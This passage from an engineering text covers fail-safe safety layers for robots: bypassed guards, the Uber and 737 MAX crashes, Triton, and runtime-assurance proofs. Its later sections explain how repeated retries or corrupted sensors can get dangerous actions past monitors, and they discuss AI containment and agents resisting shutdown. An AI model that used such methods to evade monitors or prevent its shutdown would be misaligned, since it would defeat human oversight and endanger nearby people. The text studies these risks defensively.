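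Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards such as gates, compared with 32.1% for fixed fences and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers and pressure mats. According to DGUV, people bypass light barriers and similar devices less because these hinder the work less. People therefore have less reason to disable a scanner that slows the bench arm as a worker approaches than a gate they have to open fifty times a day, and PFH calculations don't include this advantage.

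Managers often know about the bypassing. Half of the respondents (50.7%) reported a case in which a superior knew of it, and bypassing was more common in companies that tolerated it.

| | Managers tolerate bypassing | Managers don't tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently bypassed safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

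The same people gave all of these answers, and someone who has investigated an accident is more likely to have learned what the managers knew. Tolerance may therefore matter somewhat less than it appears to from the table.

Manufacturers can set a bad example too. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards at the respondents' own companies, mostly while installing or testing a machine. A few machines arrived with a substitute actuator, a part that makes a switch register the guard as closed when it is open.

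The number of injuries is uncertain. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports about 10,000 a year in Germany, some of them fatal. In the survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing in a company where they worked or advised, and another 27.1% knew of a near miss.

### Removing the motive

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, designers have to consider why anyone would want to bypass a device before they make it harder to bypass. For each task, including cleaning and fault-finding, they check whether a person can do it with the guard working, and whether a bypass would make it quicker or easier or give a better view. If so, they should change the machine. IFA has published an assessment matrix for this purpose, which DGUV recommends to manufacturers and operators.

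Suppose the bench arm stands behind a gate and drops a part 20 times a shift. Each time, the worker opens the gate, picks up the part, closes the gate and restarts the program, which takes 90 seconds longer than reaching in would. This adds up to 30 minutes in an eight-hour shift, or about 6% of the working time. Fitting a switch that is harder to defeat wouldn't reduce the delay. New gripper pads that reduced the drops to one a shift would cut it to 90 seconds and remove most of the temptation to bypass the gate.

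Some tasks require a person to stand close to a moving machine. For example, a technician has to watch the gripper up close to find out why it drops parts. If the scanner stops the arm whenever anyone comes within a metre, the technician can do the job only by disabling the scanner. The better solution is the slow mode described earlier, in which the arm moves only while the technician holds down a control.

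People could use an extra mode to bypass the safety layer during ordinary production. Having to hold the control makes that tiring, and the low speed makes it unprofitable. An arm that normally moves at 1 metre per second would take about four times as long to make each movement at 250 millimetres per second.

Under ISO 14119, designers first reduce the motive for defeating a switch as far as possible, then limit the opportunity. They can mount the switch out of reach or behind a cover, and fix it with screws that ordinary tools can't undo. They can also use a coded switch, which responds only to its own matching part and not to a spare magnet or piece of metal. These measures are meant for people who use whatever is at hand. They will delay a skilled electrician who has a few hours, but probably won't stop one.

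The layer can also check for signs of a bypass. If workers have loaded ten pallets through a gate during a shift but its switch has read "closed" the whole time, the layer can block the next start until someone inspects the switch. It can do the same if a scanner in a busy hall has measured exactly the same distances for an hour. These checks need only a counter or a timer, so they add little to what engineers have to verify.

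In the DGUV survey, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards" as a way to prevent bypassing. This category included control systems that detect bypassing and cameras that can tell people from machinery. A clear commitment by management came next, with 66.9%. The survey collected opinions and didn't test any of the measures. Smart cameras could prevent many false trips by ignoring a passing trolley, but a recognition program can mistake a crouching worker for a trolley, so it is safer to use the cameras as an extra check for bypassing than to let them decide that a robot needn't stop.

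### Developers who switch the layer off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own computer was driving. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber did this because Volvo's radars could have interfered with its own sensors.

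The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and video.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety operator looks down, where a phone is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Uber's system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, and holds back its braking |
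| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer left |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 miles per hour |

When Uber's system first detected Herzberg, the car was roughly 100 metres away. At the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped from 45 miles per hour in about 29 metres. But the system kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a cyclist. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she was walking into the car's lane.

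By the time Uber's system recognised the danger, two design decisions limited its braking. The system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system braked hard only if the collision was still avoidable. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to soften an impact.

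One second of braking at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed the car by about 16 miles per hour. It would have hit Herzberg at 23 miles per hour instead of 39, with nearly two-thirds less kinetic energy. The brakes need part of that second to build up force, so the real reduction would have been smaller, but it might still have mattered. A backup controller should therefore keep acting after the robot has left the recoverable set, because it can often reduce harm that it can no longer prevent.

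Concern about false alarms was reasonable, but a delay of this kind is easier to defend when an independent brake is still working. With Volvo's brake switched off, the operator was the only backup. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. But it also described long spells of distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, which is why an operator is a poor substitute for an automatic safety layer. It criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two operators to one.

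The NTSB objected that Uber had deactivated the Volvo systems "without replacing their full capabilities". Radar interference may have been a problem, but it could evidently be solved, because after the crash Uber made the Volvo systems available while its own computer was driving. Robot developers face the same choice when a scanner keeps interrupting an experiment. If they have to disable it, they should first replace it with something equally effective, such as a fence around the robot with nobody inside.

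Companies can also leave protection out before a product is finished. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, has accused the company of this. He sued Figure in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

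According to Gruendel's complaint, the company's Figure 02 robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes his allegation that the company abandoned the certification of its emergency stop. Gruendel also says he discovered in August 2025 that a safety feature was missing. According to Futurism, the complaint alleges that the engineer in charge removed it because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance". *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, adds that the engineer allegedly did this without the safety staff's approval.

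Figure has said that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove the allegations in court. None of the allegations had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

A trial might not show whether the robot was dangerous. One of the laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so a court could decide the case on his beliefs and the company's reasons for firing him. Figure has also introduced a newer robot since then. A company can guard against this kind of dispute by requiring someone who isn't responsible for the launch date to approve every change to the safety layer in writing.

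### When the layer does the harm

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wings appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle, which can make an aircraft stall. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

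MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing had planned a limit of 0.6 degrees but raised it during development. The pilots could tilt the stabiliser back with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Once the stabiliser had tilted far enough, pilots could not raise the nose even by pulling the control column all the way back.

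Pilots could also switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser, but an off switch only helps if people can use it while the machine is still recoverable. By the time the Ethiopian crew did so, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's redesign of MCAS in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't tilt the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to counteract it with the control column.

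A safety layer needs limits on when it can act if it moves the robot, but not if it only brakes a bolted-down arm, because an unnecessary stop there rarely hurts anyone. Suppose a delivery robot's safety layer can either brake or swerve onto the pavement. A false reading that triggers the brakes delays the robot by a few seconds, but one that triggers a swerve could send it into a pedestrian. The designer can let either of two sensors trigger the brakes but require signals from both for a swerve. If one sensor stops detecting obstacles, the robot can no longer swerve but can still stop.

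The designer should also limit how far and how often the layer can move the robot. The delivery robot might swerve once, by at most half a metre, and then stay still until a person has checked it. The robot loses working time after every false alarm, but without these limits a faulty sensor could push it further off course with each new reading, as happened to the two aircraft with MCAS.

The people around a robot also need to know what the safety layer can do. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash. A nurse who works beside a lifting robot should know that it may lower a patient by itself, and how to stop it.

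### Attackers

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which shut a plant down when conditions such as pressure or temperature become dangerous. During the attack, some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. In 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment that accused an employee of a Russian state research institute of taking part.

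The fail-safe design worked in this case, because a disturbance inside the controllers led to a shutdown. But the comparison between redundant processors is designed to catch random faults, and it isn't a reliable defense against a person who understands the system. A PFH doesn't apply to attacks either, because they don't occur at random like chip failures. An attacker could wait until people are near the robot.

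A programmable safety layer therefore needs security of its own. The measures are ordinary ones:

- The safety controller connects only to networks it needs for its job.
- Someone has to turn a physical key before the controller accepts a new program, and takes the key out afterwards.
- The controller accepts only software with a valid digital signature from the manufacturer.
- Any change to the program or its limits triggers an alarm that people will see.

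A disconnected controller doesn't receive security updates automatically. This matters little for a monitor that compares a distance with a speed, since its program may not need to change for years, but it matters more for a layer that depends on a complicated recognition program, which is another reason to keep the layer simple. Steel stops and hard-wired relays behind the controller have no software to attack.

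If a manufacturer can update 100,000 household robots over the internet, one faulty or malicious update could disable the safety layer in all of them. Updates to the safety layer should go to a few robots first, separately from updates to the main program.

### Stopping a program that might not cooperate

A stop command must not pass through the program it is meant to stop. If an emergency-stop button only sends a message to the main controller, a frozen program won't respond. A learned program with permission to edit the robot's files could also alter the code that handles the button, by mistake or because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

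The emergency stop button should open the circuit that enables the drives. The main controller can receive a copy of the signal so that it can save its data, but stopping the drives shouldn't depend on its response. A stop button in a phone app may depend on a home network and a company's servers as well as the robot's own computer, so it is a useful convenience but shouldn't be the emergency stop.

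Engineers can check in a few minutes whether a robot's stop button depends on the main program. With everyone clear of the robot, they start a slow movement, freeze the program so that the last command stays active, and press the button. If the robot keeps moving, the stop depends on the program. They can repeat the test with a program written to ignore every stop message.

### Legal duties against tampering

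According to DGUV, manufacturers and operators in Germany must now prevent incentives for bypassing as well as bypassing itself. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will also require manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate changes (under the heading "protection against corruption"). The machine must record evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not, and be able to show which version is installed.

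The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The manufacturer of a machine that learns must set the limits of its safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A learned main controller that could raise its own speed limit near people would break this rule.

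These duties are broad, and words such as "adequately" leave manufacturers a lot of room for interpretation. A log doesn't prevent tampering, but it makes tampering harder to deny, which matters in companies where managers ignore it. The duties apply only to machines that enter the market after the start date, so for many years they won't cover most robots in European factories.

Industrial robots also fall under ISO 10218:2025, which has cybersecurity requirements that the 2011 edition lacked. These requirements apply only where security affects safety, so they cover an attack that could change a speed limit but not one that steals production data.

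On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier that would let investigators trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible, but it wouldn't stop anyone from disabling a safety layer. Eight other planned standards are more relevant to that problem because they cover subjects such as mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording. The public had only from 3 to 9 December to comment.

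Two days earlier, the country's science ministry had issued separate guidelines for research and development. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for mechanisms that let people suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. That wording leaves open whether the stop must work independently of the main program.

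## What testing and proof can establish

Designers need both testing and mathematical proof. Tests on the real robot can reveal a miswired cable or a weak brake, but they can cover only a small share of what might happen. A proof can cover every command the main controller could issue, but only if the robot matches the proof's assumptions.

### Checking a real layer

The easiest check is a review on paper. Engineers list each hazard with the rule that covers it, the sensor that gives warning, the limit and the response. Gaps in the list show where protection is missing. For the Kuka robot, the list should include a guard or a design change for each of the six requirements that its monitor couldn't handle. The review can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed or a scanner connected to the wrong terminal.

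*Fault injection* can find the bad connection. Engineers deliberately break parts of the layer while the robot is moving and everyone is clear of it, then record whether the robot stops and how quickly. On the bench arm, they might unplug an encoder, connect a stop line to a live wire, freeze one safety processor, cover half of the scanner's window or delay its data by 200 milliseconds. The most useful result is often a fault with no visible effect, because the same fault could stay hidden for months in a factory.

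Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test. If engineers list 200 single faults and each test takes five minutes, testing them all takes about 17 hours. Testing the 19,900 possible pairs would take 69 days without a break, so engineers have to choose the most likely pairs, such as two faults that one power surge could cause. Fault injection also misses some design mistakes. If both processors contain the same wrong speed limit, the arm may respond correctly to every broken cable and still move too fast near people.

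Engineers measure stopping time from the moment a test object enters the scanner's field until the arm is still. They should test with the heaviest load, the highest speed and the arm's full reach, and time the stop with an instrument that isn't part of the fail-safe layer. Even then, if 300 trial stops all take less than 0.3 seconds, engineers can be 95% confident only that fewer than one stop in 100 takes longer. The trials also give little evidence of how the brakes will perform a year later. If wear lengthened the stop from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the separation distance in the earlier example would grow from 1.09 to 1.30 metres.

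Engineers therefore have to repeat some checks whenever the robot or its surroundings change.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the main controller | Whether it has gained a new route to the motors or to the layer's settings |
| Heavier gripper | Stopping times and separation distance |
| New software in the scanner | Reaction time and response to injected faults |
| Workbench moved | The list of hazards and the safety zones |

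Retesting misses the changes that nobody reports, such as a newly polished floor.

### A proof that covers any main controller

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general theorem about Simplex, in which a monitor hands control to a backup before it is too late. They used PVS, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. To apply the theorem to a particular machine, engineers choose a *handover condition*, from which the backup can still keep the machine safe, and prove three statements:

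1. At the start, the machine is within its safety limit, and either the monitor permits the main controller to run or the handover condition holds.
2. Whatever the main controller does between two checks, the machine stays within the limit. If the monitor then withdraws permission, the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the machine within the limit for as long as it runs.

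The theorem then guarantees that the machine never breaks the limit. Engineers don't have to describe the main controller in detail, so it can be a neural network.

One example is a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop at least a set distance from a wall. Suppose it can travel 8 metres before reaching that limit. The main controller can choose any acceleration up to 2 metres per second squared, and the backup brakes at the same rate. The handover condition can be that the vehicle has travelled no more than 4 metres and is moving at no more than 4 metres per second, because braking from that speed takes another 4 metres.

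The monitor has to step in before the vehicle reaches those values, since the main controller could accelerate fully until the next check. Simple arithmetic gives limits that allow for this:

| Time between checks | Highest speed at which the main controller may continue | Furthest position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3.8 m/s | 3.61 m |
| 0.5 s | 3.0 m/s | 2.25 m |
| 1 s | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | 0 m |

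With two seconds between checks, the main controller may set off from the start but must hand over at the next check. The maximum interval that Slagel and colleagues give, √((W − D)/A), is also 2 seconds here. While constructing the proof, they discovered that the system needed such a limit, which tests on a fast computer might never have revealed.

The proof still assumes one thing about the main controller, that it can't accelerate the vehicle at more than A. The motor or the drive has to enforce this limit, not the main program. If the true maximum acceleration is 3 metres per second squared and checks run every 0.5 seconds, the vehicle could overshoot its permitted 8 metres by about 1.2 metres.

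In a follow-up paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues apply the theorem to drones. They argue that human inspection, simulation and testing are either not rigorous enough or not feasible for safety-critical software. One of their proofs shows that a drone following another will not get too close to it. The proof assumes that the leader never flies slower than a set minimum speed, so it doesn't cover a leader that stops suddenly, for example by hitting a mast.

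### Deriving the switching rule

In NASA's framework, engineers have to devise the monitor's rule before they can prove that it works. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule automatically from a proof about the backup controller.

That proof is a *barrier certificate*, a measure of safety, h, much like the one in a control barrier function. The value of h is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the backup is in control, so the backup can keep the machine safe when it starts from any state in which h is positive.

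Before each command, the layer uses the current value of h and its rates of change to estimate h one control period later. It then subtracts the estimate's largest possible error. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes over. The error bound is valid only within a known operating range, so the backup also takes over if the machine might leave that range before the next check.

The cart from the earlier examples shows why the error matters. It is 1.305 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second squared. An emergency stop takes 1 metre, so h, the room left over, is 305 millimetres. The main controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for 0.1 seconds. The layer estimates from the current rate of change that h will fall by 300 millimetres, leaving 5 millimetres. But h falls faster as the cart speeds up,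 so the cart would actually end up 2.5 millimetres short of the room it needs to stop. The estimate can be off by at most 7.5 millimetres, and subtracting that amount from it makes the layer brake in time.

Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, in which a neural network controlled the voltage. The layer kept the voltage safe even when they attacked the neural network. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, needs only an approximate model with a known error bound. On average, it switched to the backup only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the automatic rule isn't much more cautious than necessary, at least in microgrids.

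Finding h is the difficult part. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, describe the search as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Damare and colleagues use two methods, one of which trains a neural network to propose a certificate. Conventional optimisation software then checks the certificate and, if it is wrong, returns evidence that guides further training. The network doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong proposal doesn't pass the check.

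### When the floor is wet

Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it at 4 metres per second squared. It stops in v²/2a, or 0.5 metres. If we ignore reaction time, engineers can prove that a layer that brakes half a metre before a wall always prevents a collision.

On a wet floor, the robot slows at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 1.0 metre to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to robots that brake at 4 metres per second squared, which this robot can't do on a wet floor.

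The proof assistant PVS can find a gap in the reasoning, but it cannot detect physical conditions that violate the proof's assumptions, such as water on the floor. Engineers should therefore list every assumption next to the proof and decide how to check it.

| Assumption | What could make it false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 4 m/s² | Water, worn tyres, a heavy load | A full braking test |
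| The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds | An overloaded processor | A watchdog with its own clock |
| The measured distance is correct | Glass, mirrors, a dirty window | A second sensor of a different type |
| The main controller can't bypass the layer | A new gripper or service cable | Tests on every path to the motors |

Everyday driving doesn't check the first assumption, because a robot that normally brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, brakes equally well on dry and wet floors. To measure its grip, the robot has to brake hard in an empty aisle. If the result is poor, the layer can lower the speed limit to 1.4 metres per second, at which the robot stops in half a metre again.

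### Keeping the proof when the main controller changes

Developers may retrain a robot's main controller every few months, and they don't want to repeat the safety argument each time. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues worked out when developers can avoid repeating it, and showed that a common way of certifying actions doesn't allow this.

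Many safety checks test each proposed action separately, for example with a learned program that scores how safe the action looks. Suppose such a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous actions. If the main controller makes one dangerous proposal and stops when the test rejects it, the chance of a dangerous movement is 5%. But many controllers propose another action after a rejection. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k dangerous proposals passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50.

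A planner that repeatedly retries blocked actions can eventually get a dangerous one past the monitor's test, even without malicious intent. A test that looked adequate with the old main controller could therefore fail with a new one that retries more often. Retrying makes no difference if the test's errors all coincide, but a designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume the worst case, in which the chances of error on each attempt add up. To keep the total at 5% over 50 attempts, the test can pass at most 0.1% of dangerous actions. Limiting the number of attempts also reduces the risk.

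Wan and colleagues recommend certifying a whole set of actions instead. The layer calculates every action it will allow in the current situation and passes a proposal only if it belongs to that set. For the cart, the set could be every acceleration below a certain value. If the set contains no dangerous action, the layer will never pass one, no matter how many proposals the main controller tries or how it chooses them. Wan and colleagues prove that this is the only way to limit the chance of carrying out a dangerous proposal regardless of which main controller makes it.

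The guarantee covers the whole run only if the main controller can reach the motors solely through the safety layer and engineers have verified the backup. It then holds even if someone replaces the main controller with a hostile one halfway through. A worse main controller makes the robot stop more often but doesn't weaken the safety bound. Engineers need a new safety argument only if they change the backup, the way the layer estimates the robot's state, or the way it calculates the permitted set.

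As with other learned information, the main controller's suggestions may make the permitted set smaller but never larger.

Small risks also add up over the thousands of decisions that a layer makes each hour. Wan and colleagues therefore advise calculating the permitted set by a procedure with no randomness, so that the only statistical uncertainty is in the robot's estimated state. Even then, if a state consists of 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% chance of being within its stated range, the chance that all of them are is only 51%.

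### When sensors can't settle the question

Suppose a robot's scanner gives the same reading whether a glass door is open or closed, and driving forward is safe only if the door is open. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of driving when the door is closed and the chance of refusing to drive when it is open must add up to at least 100%. If the fail-safe layer allows driving at most 1% of the time when the door is closed, it must refuse at least 99% of the time when the door is open. More computing power doesn't help, but an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass does. The robot could also approach so slowly that touching the door would do no harm.

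An attacker who corrupts the readings creates a harder problem, because there is no error rate to measure. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) analysed this problem for radio access networks, the base stations that connect phones to a mobile network. Monitors in these networks depend partly on reports from phones, which an attacker may own.

If one distance sensor reports a person at 2 metres and another reports the same person at half a metre, a monitor can't determine which sensor is corrupt, even if only one is. With three sensors, one of them corrupted, the two uncorrupted readings agree. In general, to withstand q corrupted channels, the monitor must be able to work out the state after losing any 2q of them. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a monitor that intervenes only when the state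 has left a set region. If the condition isn't met, an attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical readings.

The monitor doesn't always need to know the system's complete state. In a simulated network of six cells, the monitor could withstand one corrupted channel if it had to protect every cell, but three if only the total load mattered. Trusted sensors help even more. With three measurements that the attacker couldn't influence, the monitor could withstand six corrupted channels instead of two.

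A monitor without enough good channels can still check every state that fits the readings and act as if the worst one were true. In a simulated attack, a monitor that used the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings let the network reach almost 53 times its safety limit. A monitor that used the worst explanation switched to the backup in time, and the network peaked at 58% of the limit. However, this approach also let the attacker trigger the backup at will.

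The numbers apply to a simplified model of a network, but the argument about identical readings applies equally to robots. It is sensible for a bench arm to act on the worst reading, because an attacker could only interrupt production. But a forced stop could cause an injury if the robot is carrying a patient downstairs, so its designer needs sensors that the attacker can't reach.

### The argument from undecidability

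Some computer scientists argue that no monitor can be perfect because nobody can predict in general what a program will do. They start from Rice's theorem, which *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) states as "no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable". A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is decidable if one procedure gives the right answer for every program in finite time.

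Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can perfectly detect whether other programs will cause harm. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and then harms a person. This program does harm only if the computation finishes, so a perfect harm detector could determine whether any computation will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human.

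The proof is correct, but it concerns a detector that must judge every possible program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about control, notes this restriction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical safety work.

Fail-safe monitoring is easier than proving the program safe, because the layer doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Suppose a robot's program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and swings the arm at a worker if it finds one. Pérez-Acle (2026), who uses a similar example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, writes that whether such a number exists is an open problem, so nobody can currently establish whether the program is safe. The layer can work without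 an answer to that problem. If the program ever commands the swing, the layer compares the arm's speed with the distance to the worker and blocks the movement.

Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. But a gatekeeper that approves only programs it can show to be safe will never approve an unsafe one, though it will also reject some safe ones. A layer at the drives can apply the same principle to individual commands, letting through only those it can show to be safe.

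Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting a superintelligence to programs simple enough to verify would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. A safety layer at the drives lets the main program be arbitrarily complex, because it restricts only what reaches the motors. Their argument is stronger against a layer meant to prevent all harm, because a robot could persuade someone to mix bleach with ammonia without making any movement that the layer would block.

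A layer that refuses whatever it can't show to be safe makes the robot less useful. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on small, complete models of programs, using a crude test that approved a model only if it contained no forbidden operation. The test never approved an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it approved fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five. In the wet-floor example, a layer that always assumed poor grip would limit the robot to 1.4 metres per second instead of 2, making it about 30% slower even on dry days. Better sensors and more precise rules can reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

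### Do the main controller's aims still matter?

A different approach is to design the main controller so that it has no reason to resist being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot proposes an action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. It has three choices:

- It can act immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
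- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can wait and let the human decide whether to allow the action or switch it off.

The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better when the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

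*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she declines, the value is zero, so asking is worth 18 on average.

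The result depends on Alice making good decisions. If she gave the wrong answer with the same probability whatever the hotel's value, asking would be worth less than booking without asking once that probability exceeded about 31%. A more confident assistant tolerates far less error. If it estimates that the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so it would book without asking her if her error rate were above about 1.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also find that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful.

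Other objections concern the robot's reasoning. Neth points out that a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to learn what the human thinks, because the answer could be misleading. The robot may also mishear the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) shows that when the human and the AI have different information, letting them exchange a limited amount of it can make the AI defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

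In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even if they have to give something up to do so. But the paper also describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that can't interfere with its own shutdown, so whether it shuts down depends only on the people who run it and not on its aims.

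Safety engineers try to put every robot in MuZero's position by assuming nothing about the main controller's goals and connecting the stop circuit where the program can't reach it. This is the better basis for a fail-safe layer, because engineers can test a circuit far more thoroughly than a neural network's goals. Isolating the circuit is harder when the robot has hands, because it could unplug a cable or cover a scanner. The designer has to keep those parts out of the robot's reach and make the robot stop if a scanner is covered.

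The main controller's aims also affect how far engineers can rely on its good record. The earlier limit of one joint failure in 100,000 occasions assumes that the controller will keep behaving as it did in tests. If it instead looked for flaws in the monitor, the limit would depend only on the engineers' 99% confidence in the monitor and would rise to one in 100.

The main controller's goals matter most for harm that the fail-safe layer can't measure, such as the danger of handing someone bleach near ammonia. If the controller is uncertain what the person wants and treats their answer as useful information, it has a reason to ask before handing over the bleach.
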